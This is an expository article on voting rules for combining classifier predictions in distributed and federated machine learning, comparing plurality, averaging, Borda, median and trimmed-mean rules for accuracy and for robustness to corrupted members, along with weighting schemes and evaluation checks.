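# Voting rules for combining predictions in distributed machine learning: accuracy and robustness

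## What is being combined, and the main voting rules

In machine learning, a voting rule is a procedure that takes the predictions of several models for one input and returns a single prediction. The models are the members of the group (papers also call them weak learners, base classifiers, clients, experts or agents), and the procedure that combines their outputs, usually on a server, is the aggregator. The practice is old, and Kuncheva (2001), in *Combining classifiers*, listed sixteen names for it. The usual aim is to be more accurate than any single member. When the members belong to different owners or run on different machines, another aim is for the combined prediction to stay reliable even if some members fail or are corrupted.

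### Combining predictions instead of parameters

In the distributed setting, each member trains on its own data, often on its own machine, and the aggregator combines the members' outputs. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, place this setting between the older settings of classical ensemble learning and federated learning. In classical ensemble learning, several models learn from the same dataset, typically on one machine, and vote at the end. In federated learning, the participants keep their data private and train a single shared model. The distributed setting combines private data with voting, and Andreina and colleagues also let each member choose its own architecture and training procedure.

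The difference from federated learning is easiest to see in the formulas. In FedAvg, the standard federated algorithm, a server sends out the current parameters θ, each participant trains them further on its own data and returns them, and the server takes the average:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} \theta_t^{(i)}$$

where $S_t$ is the set of participants in round t. After many rounds one model remains, and it alone answers queries. A voting system leaves the members' parameters alone and averages later, once for every input x: it computes $\sum_i w_i h_i(x)$, where $h_i$ is the finished model of member i and $w_i$ its weight. Averaging parameters entry by entry requires models of identical shape, whereas averaging predictions only requires that the members agree on the list of classes. The price is that every member has to run on every query. *One-Shot Federated Learning*,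 an early proposal to combine local models after a single round of communication, already raised this problem for networks with thousands to millions of devices, and *One-Shot Federated Learning* (2019) suggested keeping only a selected subset of the models.

In *Revisiting Ensembling in One-Shot Federated Learning*, Allouah, Dhasade and colleagues (2024) show how much the choice of what to combine matters. They divided CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, among 20 clients at three degrees of unevenness. Averaging the clients' parameters once gave accuracies of 10.4%, 13.6% and 17.4%, from the most uneven division to the least, where guessing gives 10%. An equally weighted ensemble of the local models reached 15.7%, 39.6% and 48.4%. Many rounds of joint training do far better than either. FedAdam, a multi-round federated algorithm, beat Co-Boosting, a strong single-round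 method, by 13.7 to 26.9 points, but used more than forty times as much communication. So I don't expect a vote to be the most accurate option where joint training is possible. The case for voting is strongest where the models already exist and their owners cannot or will not retrain them.

Papers also differ on what the aggregator can access. In the experiment just described, the server receives the local models. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) leaves the models with their owners and gives the server only a probability vector from each. *Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more strictly, requiring that nobody can see a member's individual prediction in readable form. Its system splits models and inputs into secret shares, lets several computing parties work on the shares, and reconstructs only the final output. Under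 this definition, an operator cannot inspect the members' predictions for outliers, and any check for manipulation has to run inside the protected computation.

### What a member can send

The usual classification of what members send, which O'Reilly's *Combining Label Outputs* takes from Xu and colleagues, has three levels. A member can send a single class label, with no alternatives or indication of its certainty. It can also send a ranking of the classes, which doesn't show how far apart they are, or a number for each class, most often a probability. A variant of this last format, used with neural networks, is to send logits, the raw scores from which the networks compute probabilities. An aggregator can turn probabilities into a ranking and a ranking into a label, but it cannot reverse either step, so the format limits which voting rules it can use.

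It also limits how much information the members reveal. *TallyTrain* (2026) calculates that a label reveals at most log₂ C bits per query, where C is the number of classes, and a vector of 32-bit numbers at most 32C bits. With ten classes, these limits are about 3.3 bits and 320 bits. The same counting gives a limit of log₂(C!) bits for a full ranking, or about 22 bits with ten classes. These are channel capacities, and the actual leak may be much smaller.

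Membership inference is a privacy leak in which an attacker works out whether a particular example was in the training data. A probability vector helps the attacker by showing how close an input lies to the boundary between two classes. *TallyTrain* counts it as an advantage of labels that they remove this clue, but I think this holds only while the attacker is limited to a fixed list of inputs. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) altered inputs and checked whether the label changed, and this attack worked as well as attacks that use confidence scores. Labels reveal less per query, but an attacker who can make many queries may recover much of the missing information.

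Raw scores carry a privacy risk and a robustness risk. *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (2026) describes how a server that follows the protocol but studies what it receives can infer the clients' private models from their scores. The robustness risk arises because raw scores have no upper limit, so a single enormous score can outweigh all the others in an average. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, which limits how far one member can shift the average. Dhasade and colleagues tested COPUR, an earlier defence that works on raw scores, with corrupted members that reversed their scores and multiplied them. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 16, or the number of corrupted members from 1 to 4, reduced COPUR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost to chance.

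### The rules

Each of n members assigns probabilities to K classes. Member i gives class k the probability $p_{ik}$, and $v_i$ is the class to which member i gives the highest probability.

Under plurality, each member names $v_i$ and the class with the most votes wins:

$$\arg\max_k \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{v_i = k\}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Strict majority uses the same count but returns class k only if it has more than n/2 votes, and otherwise abstains. Papers don't use these two names consistently. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) describe "majority voting" as choosing the class with the most votes, but their formula requires more than half. The two definitions agree for their three-member systems, but if five members split 2–1–1–1, the class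 with two votes wins only under the verbal definition.

Averaging, or soft voting, uses all the probabilities:

$$\arg\max_k \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ik}$$

Weights can replace the factor 1/n. *Towards One-shot Federated Learning* (2025) gives two basic choices: equal weights, and weights proportional to each client's amount of data. For votes, another option is to weight each member by the logarithm of the odds that it is right. The survey's formula averages raw scores rather than probabilities. Since a raw score is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant for each member, adding raw scores across members picks the same class as multiplying their probabilities. With multiplication, one member can nearly rule out a class by giving it a probability close to zero. In Kuncheva's example with five members and three classes, one member reports (0, 0, 1). Averaging chooses the second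 class, with 0.46 against 0.42 for the third, but multiplying gives the second class zero and chooses the third, with a product of 0.0032.

Confidence-weighted voting lies between plurality and averaging. Each member votes for its top class only, and the vote counts for as much as the probability behind it:

$$\arg\max_k \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{v_i = k\}\, p_{i v_i}$$

Both this rule and averaging rely on each member's probabilities reflecting how often it is right. Gao and colleagues warn that these probabilities may be miscalibrated, so a member reporting 0.9 may be right much less than 90% of the time.

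In the Borda count, each member ranks the K classes. A class earns K − 1 points for each first place, K − 2 for each second place, and so on down to zero, and the class with the most points wins. The winner can differ from the plurality winner. Cornelio, Donini and colleagues (2019), in *Voting with Random Classifiers (VORACE)*, give an example with three members and four classes, where two members rank the classes 1, 4, 2, 3 and the third ranks them 4, 2, 3, 1. Plurality chooses class 1 by two votes to one, but Borda chooses class 4 by seven points to six, because no member ranks it lower than second. They also note that with only two classes, Borda and plurality both reduce to majority voting. Averaging can still give a different result from majority voting in that case, because a confident minority can outweigh a less confident majority.

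The last two rules come from robust statistics and treat each class separately. The coordinate-wise median takes, for every class, the middle one of the n reported probabilities, and the class with the highest median wins. The trimmed mean sorts the n values for a class, drops the f lowest and the f highest, and averages the rest:

$$\mathrm{TM}_k = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{i=f+1}^{n-f} p_{(i)k}$$

where $p_{(i)k}$ is the i-th smallest value for class k. With f = 0 this is plain averaging. With an odd number of members and f = (n − 1)/2 only the middle value is left, and it is the median. The trimming goes class by class, so the rule may drop a member's figure for one class and keep its figure for another.

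All of these rules need a way to handle ties. Dhasade and colleagues break them arbitrarily, Gao and colleagues return no output, and VORACE uses the prediction of the member with the best validation accuracy. An aggregator can also be a small trained network instead of a fixed formula.

### Five members, three classes

Take classes A, B and C. Three members report (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and two report (0.06, 0.90, 0.04).

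| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (votes) | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Borda count (points) | 8 | 7 | 0 | A |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | A |
| Averaging | 0.324 | 0.600 | 0.076 | B |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0 | B |
| Trimmed mean, f = 1 | 0.353 | 0.567 | 0.080 | B |

Strict majority also returns A, since three of five is more than half. The rules differ in how much weight they give to a confident prediction. The three members that rank A first do so by a small margin, while the two that rank B first give it a probability close to 1. Plurality, Borda and the median ignore this difference in confidence or limit its effect.

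Small changes would reverse some of the results in the table. Borda's 8–7 result depends on how the two confident members rank A and C, the classes they consider unlikely. If they moved 0.02 of probability from A to C, reporting (0.04, 0.90, 0.06), they would rank C above A, and A would fall to six points and lose to B, which has seven. Averaging and the confidence-weighted vote agree here, but they would choose different classes if the same two members were a little less confident. With (0.25, 0.70, 0.05), averaging still chooses B, by 0.52 to 0.40, while the weighted vote chooses A, by 1.5 to 1.4. The trimmed mean's choice also changes when f rises to 2, because with five members it is then the median.

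B is the better answer if the two confident members trained on data that cover this kind of input well and the other three did not. Plurality then discards the most useful information available. This is quite plausible in a distributed setting, where the members' data can differ a great deal. But if an attacker controls the two confident members, averaging lets the attacker decide the result, and B is the worse answer. The five vectors are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only these vectors can distinguish the cases. The choice has to rest on other information, such as the members' past accuracy or a limit on how many of them an attacker could plausibly control. The f in the trimmed mean is such a limit, and f = 1 is too low when two members are manipulated.

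### Where an attacker can intervene

An attacker can reach the system through the input, the training data, or what a member sends. A rule that protects against one of these may do nothing against another.

An attacker who targets the input leaves the members alone and replaces x with some x′ that differs too little for a person to notice. The change must satisfy $\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$, and Andreina and colleagues set the limit ε at 8/255. Every member receives the same altered input, and the attack succeeds if enough of them make wrong predictions. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the alteration on its own substitute models and hopes that it also works on the members. Medians and trimmed means offer no particular protection against input attacks, because if the alteration causes the same error in four members out of five, the rule discards the correct prediction as an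 outlier.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts training data or, in joint training, the updates that participants exchange. One corrupted example can affect at most one member if the members' training sets do not overlap, but it can affect all of them if they draw their training data from a common pool.

At the output, a manipulated member (also called Byzantine in the literature) can send anything the format allows. Dhasade and colleagues assume that up to f of the n members, with f below n/2, may return arbitrary probability vectors. The server does not know which members these are, and they may change from one query to the next. Protection against f manipulated members also protects against poisoning that reaches at most f members, because a member that learned from corrupted data cannot do anything worse than send an arbitrary output. This protection does not extend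 to altered inputs, which may affect all n members.

### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the system classifies correctly. If the system can abstain, the evaluator also has to decide whether to count abstentions as errors or exclude them, which may change the figure a lot.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a given attack fails, but papers define failure differently. Andreina and colleagues count an attack as successful when it changes the prediction for an input, and subtract the success rate from one. A wrong prediction that the attack leaves unchanged therefore counts towards robust accuracy. In one of their CIFAR-10 settings, with seven members of varied architectures and optimizers, clean accuracy is 0.79 and robust accuracy against an attack they label SAM is 0.80. Robust accuracy could not exceed clean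 accuracy if the original prediction also had to be correct. These two figures alone show only that the share of inputs with a prediction both correct and unchanged is between 0.59 and 0.79.

Dhasade and colleagues compare the output with the true label instead. Their worst-case risk counts an input as an error if any permitted corruption of up to f vectors leads to a wrong class. They proved that this risk is at most the error of a reference rule, such as averaging, without corruption, plus the share of inputs on which corruption can make the robust rule differ from the reference. Experiments can only approximate the worst case because they try a limited number of attacks. With 17 members, four of them corrupted, plain averaging on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 65.4% under an attack that reverses the members' scores and 24.6% under a stronger, gradient-based search. Robust accuracy is therefore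 hard to interpret without knowing the attack. Even the lowest accuracy across several attacks may overestimate worst-case accuracy, since different attacks can succeed on different inputs.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly and for which it is proven that no attack within a stated limit can change the prediction. Under plurality voting, a manipulated member can at most move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two, so f manipulated members cannot overturn a lead of more than 2f votes. A five-to-nothing vote is therefore safe against two manipulated members, while the three-to-two vote for A above is not safe against even one. If robust accuracy counts only inputs classified correctly both before and after the attack, it cannot be lower than certified accuracy for the same limit or higher than clean accuracy.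 A large gap between certified and robust accuracy means that either the proof underestimates the system's robustness or the evaluators have not yet found the attack that works.

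## Choosing a rule when all members are honest

If every member reports its real prediction, a vote can improve on the members only when they make mistakes on different inputs. The size of the improvement depends on how their errors overlap, often more than on whether the rule is plurality, averaging or ranking.

### Independent errors

Take two classes and three members that are each right on 70% of inputs, and assume that one member's mistakes carry no information about another's. The vote is right when at least two members are right. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the vote is right 78.4% of the time. For any odd number n of members with accuracy p, the same count gives

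$$P_n = \sum_{i=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

This comes to 83.7% with five members and 87.4% with seven. Each extra pair of members adds less than the last, with gains of 8.4, 5.3 and 3.7 points. The Marquis de Condorcet published the underlying result about juries in 1785. As n grows, $P_n$ approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below it, so voting reduces accuracy when members are worse than chance.

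*On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) gives a limit on the vote's error when no member errs on more than a share q of inputs, with q below one half:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2\left(\frac{n+1}{2} - nq\right)^2}{n}\right)$$

For members with 30% error, the theorem's upper limit on the vote's error is about 36% with seven members, far above the true 12.6%, but only 0.02% with 101. The theorem is stated for any number of members but holds only for odd numbers, because its voting rule gives ties to class 1. For example, if all inputs belong to class 0 and two members each err 30% of the time, the vote errs on 51% of inputs, which exceeds the formula's limit of 44.5%.

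With more than two classes, a plurality vote can be correct even when fewer than half the members are right, as long as the wrong votes are split among several classes, so $P_n$ is a lower limit on its accuracy. Cornelio and colleagues also derive a closed formula for any number of classes, but I wouldn't rely on it, because their worked example for three members that are each right 80% of the time gives a higher accuracy than the 89.6% found by direct counting with ties treated as failures.

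### When errors coincide

Members that learn from similar data by similar methods tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. If three members are identical, their vote has the same 70% accuracy as one member alone.

Partial overlap can be worse than complete overlap. Suppose three members sort ten inputs into two classes, and each is wrong on four. The twelve errors can fall in several ways:

| How the errors fall | Inputs with 0, 1, 2, 3 members wrong | Inputs on which any two members disagree | Inputs on which the vote is wrong |
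|---|---|---|---|
| Identical members | 6, 0, 0, 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Errors in pairs | 4, 0, 6, 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Mostly separate errors | 2, 6, 0, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Errors as separate as possible | 0, 9, 0, 1 | 6 | 1 |

When the errors come in pairs, two members are wrong together on each of six inputs, and each of the three possible pairs is wrong on two of them. The two wrong members outvote the correct one, so members with 60% accuracy produce a vote with 40% accuracy. No arrangement of twelve errors makes the vote less accurate, because each wrong result takes at least two wrong votes. In a group of any size, a wrong result requires at least half the members to be wrong, so the vote's error rate cannot exceed twice the members' average error rate. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the same limit.

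Errors also coincide when one class is harder than the other. In *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, Zhu (2018) showed that with two equally common classes, a large vote reliably helps only if the members average at least 50% accuracy on each class. Suppose members are right on 95% of inputs from one class and 45% from the other, with independent errors within each class. Their overall accuracy is 70%, as in the jury example, but a vote of three reaches only 70.9% and a vote of seven 69.6%. With more members, the accuracy falls towards 50% because the majority ends up assigning every input to the same class.

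Correlation can also put a floor under the error. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models each member with a hidden score that has two parts, one common to all members (the difficulty of the input, for instance) and one of its own. A member errs when its score falls below a threshold. Adding members averages out their individual parts but leaves the common part, and the vote's error approaches

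$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-a)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where a is each member's accuracy, ρ the correlation between hidden scores and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With 70% accuracy and ρ = 0.5, the floor is 22.9%. An unlimited number of such members does worse than three independent ones, which err on 21.6% of inputs. Even ρ = 0.1 leaves a floor of 4.9%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that committees of different language models keep the correlation of their errors low enough for voting to work in practice. That is a weaker claim than independence, and it doesn't justify using the jury formula to forecast the gain.

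### Competence and disagreement

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, introduced a condition, called competence, that guarantees that the vote is no worse than the average member. Let W be the share of members that are wrong on a given input. A group is competent if, for every t from 0 to 1/2,

$$P\left(W \in [t, 1/2)\right) \ge P\left(W \in [1/2, 1-t]\right)$$

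The left side is the share of inputs on which at least a fraction t of the members, but fewer than half, are wrong. The right side is the share on which at least half the members, but no more than a fraction 1 − t, are wrong.

At t = 0, the condition only requires that a majority of members be right on at least half of all inputs, which doesn't guarantee that the vote is as accurate as the average member. Suppose that all three members are correct on seven of ten inputs, and that a different pair is wrong on each of the other three. Each member is right on 80% of inputs, but the vote is right on only 70%. The condition fails at t = 1/3 because no input has exactly one wrong member to offset the three inputs that have two.

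The guarantee follows from this kind of offsetting. Take an input on which a share w of the members is wrong and wins the vote. If the members are competent, this input can be paired with another on which the vote is right but a share of at least 1 − w is wrong. Over the two inputs, the vote makes one error and the average member makes at least w + (1 − w) = 1. The vote is right on all the remaining inputs, so its overall error rate is no higher than the average member's.

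Theisen and colleagues estimated W on test data for neural networks, random forests and other groups, and found that the competence condition held across a wide range of tasks. Most members of these groups were trained on the same dataset or random resamples of it. The condition could fail more easily when each member is trained on a different and uneven part of the data, so an operator in the distributed setting still has to check it.

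Competence rules out harm on average but leaves the size of the gain open. Theisen and colleagues relate the gain to disagreement. Let L be the average member's error and D the share of inputs on which two randomly drawn members predict different classes, where the draw may pick the same member twice. For a competent group and K classes, they proved that the fraction r of the average error that voting removes satisfies

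$$\frac{D}{L} \;\ge\; r \;\ge\; \frac{2(K-1)}{K}\cdot\frac{D}{L} - \frac{3K-4}{K}$$

If D/L is 0.3, voting removes at most 30% of the average error. With two classes, it removes at least a fraction D/L − 1 of that error, so at least 40% if D/L is 1.4.

In six of the eight settings that Theisen and colleagues measured, the reduction in error from voting rose almost linearly with D/L, with a correlation of at least 0.96. In the other two, the correlation was about 0.8. For groups of 25 BERT language models fine-tuned on each of seven text tasks, the ratio stayed below 1 and voting reduced error only a little. Image networks that made no errors on their own training data also tended to have low ratios and small gains, while random forests still benefited from voting. Voting among large networks that have all memorised the same training set may therefore not improve accuracy enough to justify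 the extra computation.

The competence check is still necessary when members disagree often. In the table above, members with paired errors and members with mostly separate errors have the same accuracy and disagree equally often, but the vote is wrong on six inputs when errors are paired and on two when they are mostly separate.

### Predicting the gain from more members

Training or recruiting members costs money, so it helps to estimate the vote of a large group from a small one. Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, do this with a quantity they call polarization:

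$$\eta = \frac{P(W > 1/2)}{E[W^2]}$$

Polarization, η, is the share of inputs on which more than half the members are wrong, divided by the average of the squared share of wrong members. It ranges from 0 to 4 and is high when narrow wrong majorities are common, because they make the vote wrong with the fewest individual errors. The three independent members with 70% accuracy have η = 0.216/0.16 = 1.35. Kim and colleagues proved that η is at most 2 for any competent group, so the members with paired errors, who have η = 2.25, are not competent.

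With two classes, the denominator equals L − D/2, so for an odd number of members the vote's error is exactly η(L − D/2). This only restates the definition unless η is known in advance. Kim and colleagues found that η was nearly constant for a given dataset, whatever the architecture or training settings. They conjecture that it is below 4/3 for independently trained networks that make no errors on their training data. In their tests on several datasets, all but one of such networks were consistent with the conjecture. It remains unproved, and the related theorem only limits η to the larger of 4/3 and a second quantity estimated from data, which can exceed 4/3.

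The disagreement among N members is roughly (N − 1)/N times its value in a very large group. Measurements on three members, marked here with a subscript 3, therefore give an estimate for N:

$$L_N^{\text{vote}} \approx \eta_3\left[L_3 + \frac{3(N-1)}{2N}\left(\varepsilon_3 L_3 - \frac{D_3}{2}\right)\right]$$

The term ε₃ corrects for pairs of members that are both wrong but predict different classes, and is zero when there are only two classes. In tests with image classifiers on five datasets, these estimates were close to the actual error. The formula also implies diminishing returns from adding members. A group of N achieves 1 − 3/N of the gain available beyond three members, which is two thirds with nine members and 90% with thirty.

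The estimate assumes that polarization stays constant as the group grows, which is not true for independent members. If each member is 70% accurate, the formula gives an error of 16.2% for seven members and never less than about 12% for larger groups. The correct error is 12.6% for seven members and approaches zero as the group grows. I would use the estimate for similar networks trained independently on the same data, where the tests support it, and treat it as a rough guide elsewhere.

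### Comparisons of rules on the same members

VORACE, the system of Cornelio and colleagues, provides a direct comparison of rules. They took 23 small public datasets, 12 of them with more than two classes, and generated decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines with partly random settings. Each rule then combined the same members' outputs. The rules included Copeland, which compares the classes two at a time and chooses the class that wins the most of these contests. The measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions of a class that are correct) and recall (the share of that class's inputs that the system finds). Cornelio and colleagues reported these averages in the short version of the paper, published in 2020:

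| Rule | More than two classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.947 | 0.873 |
| Summed probabilities | 0.946 | 0.855 |
| Copeland | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| Borda | 0.938 | 0.873 |

Summing the probabilities selects the same class as averaging them. With more than two classes, the scores for plurality, averaging and Copeland are within 0.002 of one another. In the longer version of the paper, averaging scores highest, at 0.9416, compared with 0.9413 for plurality. On a single dataset, the scores typically had a standard deviation of about 0.04 across 100 runs. The three rules therefore performed about equally well on average when many varied members had learned from the same data. The differences are too small to establish which rule is best, and they provide little evidence about members with uneven data.

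The differences on some individual datasets are larger than the averages. On "vowel", which has 11 classes, Cornelio and colleagues measured 0.948 for Borda and 0.986 for plurality. On "letter", which has 26, they measured 0.931 and 0.959. A likely reason is that Borda gives points for the order of classes to which a member gives very low probabilities, and with many classes this order is mostly noise. On "autos", however, Borda scored higher than plurality, with 0.802 against 0.785. With two classes, averaging scored 0.015 lower than majority voting on average, and more than a third of this gap came from one dataset of spam emails. On that dataset, averaging scored 0.880 with a standard deviation of 0.129, while majority voting scored 0.942 with a standard deviation of 0.011, so averaging must have failed badly in some runs.

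Adding members made more difference than switching between the leading rules. Plurality's average F1 rose from 0.889 with five members to 0.901 with ten and 0.907 with fifty. The average individual member scored about 0.86.

More recent papers often recommend a rule for general reasons. *Fusion-Based Brain Tumor Classification Using Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025) recommends averaging for medical images because it often gives more stable and accurate predictions. VORACE's two-class results show that this is not a safe general assumption. *Transformer-Based Active Learning for Data-Efficient Vaccine Epitope Selection in PRRS* (2026) treats the choice between majority voting, averaging and confidence weighting as a setting to tune, which seems more sensible.

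*UNAD+* (Alzubi and Stahl, 2026) compares two voting rules on a group of 100 detectors that label network traffic as benign or as an attack. Half the detectors were local outlier factor models and half were isolation forests, two standard methods for finding unusual data, and all were trained only on benign traffic. Replacing the simple majority with a vote weighted by each detector's F1 on validation data lowered the group's F1 from 75.19% to 74.91% on the CICIDS2017 dataset and from 93.38% to 93.16% on NSL-KDD. The system's headline scores, above 98%, come from a further classifier that corrects the vote, so they are not evidence for either rule.

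### Ties and abstention

Simple majority voting in UNAD+ tied on 15.1% of predictions on CICIDS2017 and 2.5% on NSL-KDD, and the system labelled every tied input benign. If 100 detectors voted independently, each with the same probability of flagging an input, they would split 50–50 at most 8% of the time. The 15.1% rate suggests that on many CICIDS2017 inputs the 50 detectors of one type voted largely as a block against the 50 of the other. Weighting the votes removed the ties because the two sides' total weights were almost never equal.

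The slightly higher F1 of the simple majority should count in its favour, although Alzubi and Stahl discount it because the rule is biased towards benign predictions. The bias comes from labelling ties as benign, which is part of the rule and a reasonable guess, since about 80% of the traffic in CICIDS2017 is benign. With weighting, recall rose from 79.92% to 81.14% while precision fell from 70.99% to 69.57%, which implies about 2.3 additional false alarms for each additional attack detected. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful a missed attack is. An operator more concerned about missed attacks could also keep the simple majority and label ties as attacks.

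Papers that use the same name for a rule can treat ties in opposite ways. *FIBER* (2026) combines 14 detectors of machine-generated text and requires more than half of them to agree, so a 7–7 split counts as human-written. The majority vote in *Transformer-Based Active Learning for Data-Efficient Vaccine Epitope Selection in PRRS* predicts the positive class with only half the votes. Even within the long VORACE paper, the method description gives ties to the member with the best validation accuracy, but the experiments broke them lexicographically, by the order of the class names.

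In the jury example, accuracy on each class depends on how ties are broken. With four independent members who are each 70% accurate, at least three are right on 65.2% of inputs, and the vote ties on 26.5%. Breaking ties with a coin toss brings the accuracy to 78.4%, the same as with three members. If every tie goes to the same class instead, the vote is right on 91.6% of the inputs from that class and 65.2% of the others.

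The aggregator can also abstain when the vote ties, as Gao and colleagues' strict majority rule does. In the four-member example, it would then answer 73.5% of queries, 88.6% of them correctly. Abstaining is useful if a person or a slower system can take over the remaining queries. If somebody has to act on every prediction, the relevant accuracy is still 65.2%.

### When averaging needs calibrated probabilities

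Averaging relies on the members being calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often they are right. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that averaging is equivalent to a vote whose weights change with each input. With two classes, a member's weight is the difference between the probabilities it gives them. A member that gives its preferred class 0.9 has a weight of 0.8, and one that gives 0.6 has a weight of 0.2, so it takes more than four members at 0.6 to outvote one at 0.9.

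Suppose that one member gives class B a probability of 0.9 and two members each give class A 0.6. Averaging chooses B, with an average of 0.57. If the confident member is right only 60% of the time when it reports 0.9, its calibrated probability is 0.6, and averaging the calibrated probabilities chooses A, with 0.53. Calibration therefore matters most when some members overstate their confidence more than others, which is quite likely if their owners used different architectures and training methods. Calibration makes no difference on inputs where all members prefer the same class, because averaging chooses that class anyway. If all members report probabilities very close to 0 or 1, averaging gives nearly the same results as plurality and loses its main advantage.

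Even when members are calibrated, their average probability can differ from the probability that the group is right. Suppose there are two equally common classes and three independent members, each always 70% accurate. If all three give the same class a probability of 0.7, their average is also 0.7, but that class is correct 92.7% of the time (0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027)). An aggregator that abstains below a certain average probability should therefore set this threshold using the group's measured accuracy.

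Averaging is also useful for estimating proportions. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) considers models that estimate how individual people would vote. If each person in a group has a 60% probability of voting for the Democrats, averaging gives the party the correct share of 60%, while majority voting assigns every person to the Democrats and gives the party 100%. The averaged share is accurate only if the estimated probabilities are about right for the group as a whole.

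### Checks on held-out data

These checks need labelled inputs that no member has trained on and that resemble the queries the system will receive.

1. Fix the measure and the treatment of ties before looking at any results. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) found that its methods for selecting a subset of members could achieve high accuracy but low F1, or the reverse, so a measure chosen afterwards can favour almost any candidate.

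2. Record the accuracy of each member, overall and by class, and compare the vote with the best single member as well as the average. Competence guarantees only that the vote is no worse than the average member. With two classes, an average accuracy below 50% on either class is a warning that more members may make the vote worse.

3. Count the inputs on which 0, 1, 2 and so on members are wrong, and check competence. With five members this takes three comparisons: inputs with 0 to 2 wrong members must be at least as numerous as those with 3 to 5, those with 1 or 2 as those with 3 or 4, and those with exactly 2 as those with exactly 3. With an even number of members, any input on which exactly half are wrong violates the original condition. Kim and colleagues suggest breaking ties by giving one member slightly more weight, and the shares of wrong members then have to include that extra weight.

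4. Measure how often the members disagree, and divide by their average error. If the ratio is well below 1, the group offers little beyond a single member. Disagreement needs no labels, so the operator can keep measuring it on live queries and investigate if it changes.

5. Compare the candidate rules on the same inputs, and look only at those where exactly one of two rules is right. Suppose that there are 60 such inputs among 2,000, and that averaging is right on 34 of them and plurality on 26. Averaging leads by 0.4 points of accuracy, but two equally good rules would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time. In that case I would choose on other grounds, such as cost, privacy or resistance to manipulation.

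6. If averaging is a candidate, group each member's predictions by stated confidence and compare this confidence with the actual accuracy. If the members differ widely, correct their probabilities before averaging, or use plurality.

7. Measure the final choice on a separate set of inputs. *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026) evaluated 13 groups of between 3 and 45 members and ranked them on a validation split reserved for selection. The winner of such a comparison usually owes part of its lead to chance, and its score on the data used to select it is likely to be too high.

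## Setting the weights

Unlike an equal vote, a weighted vote lets the operator use what they know about the members' accuracy. But it also gives some members more power over the result, so an attacker who takes over one of them can change the result more than under an equal vote.

### The best weights for independent members

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, equally common. Member i is right with probability $p_i$ whichever class is correct, and the members err independently. If A is correct, a given set of votes has a probability equal to the product of $p_i$ for every member that voted A and $1 - p_i$ for every member that voted B. If B is correct, the two factors change places. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

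$$\frac{P(\text{votes} \mid A)}{P(\text{votes} \mid B)} = \prod_{i \text{ votes } A} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \prod_{i \text{ votes } B} \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

A is the more probable answer when this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the condition becomes a weighted vote in which each member counts for

$$w_i = \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Each member's weight is the logarithm of the odds that the member is right. With these weights, the rule picks the more probable class for every possible set of votes, so no other rule that uses only the votes can be right more often.

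Nitzan and Paroush published the result in 1982. In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2018) consider independence its only truly restrictive assumption, because an operator can easily estimate how common each class is. If 90% of inputs belong to class A, the operator adds log 9, or 2.20, to A's total, as if one more member with 90% accuracy had voted for A. A member whose accuracy differs between the two classes needs two weights, one for each class it can vote for.

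Dependence between members is harder to correct for. If three identical members have 70% accuracy and a fourth, independent member has 80%, the formula gives each copy a weight of 0.85 and the fourth member 1.39. The three copies together outvote the fourth member whenever they disagree with it, so the vote is right 70% of the time. Counting the copies as one member would raise this to 80%.

The formula also changes with more than two classes. Liu and Etesami (2025) point out in *Online Mixture of Experts* that the proof of optimality covers only two classes. If wrong votes are spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong classes, the same derivation gives a weight of log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). With ten classes, a member that is right 40% of the time has a weight of 1.79. The two-class formula would give it a weight of −0.41 and count its vote against the class it chose.

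### One strong member and four weak ones

Suppose one member has 90% accuracy and four have 60%, with two classes and independent errors. The strong member gets a weight of 2.20 and the others get 0.41 each. The four weak members' weights total only 1.62, so the strong member decides every vote and the combined accuracy is 90%. With equal weights, it would be 78.6%.

If an attacker takes over the strong member and makes it wrong on every input, the weighted vote is always wrong. The equal vote is still right when at least three of the four weak members are right, which happens 47.5% of the time. That is slightly worse than tossing a coin.

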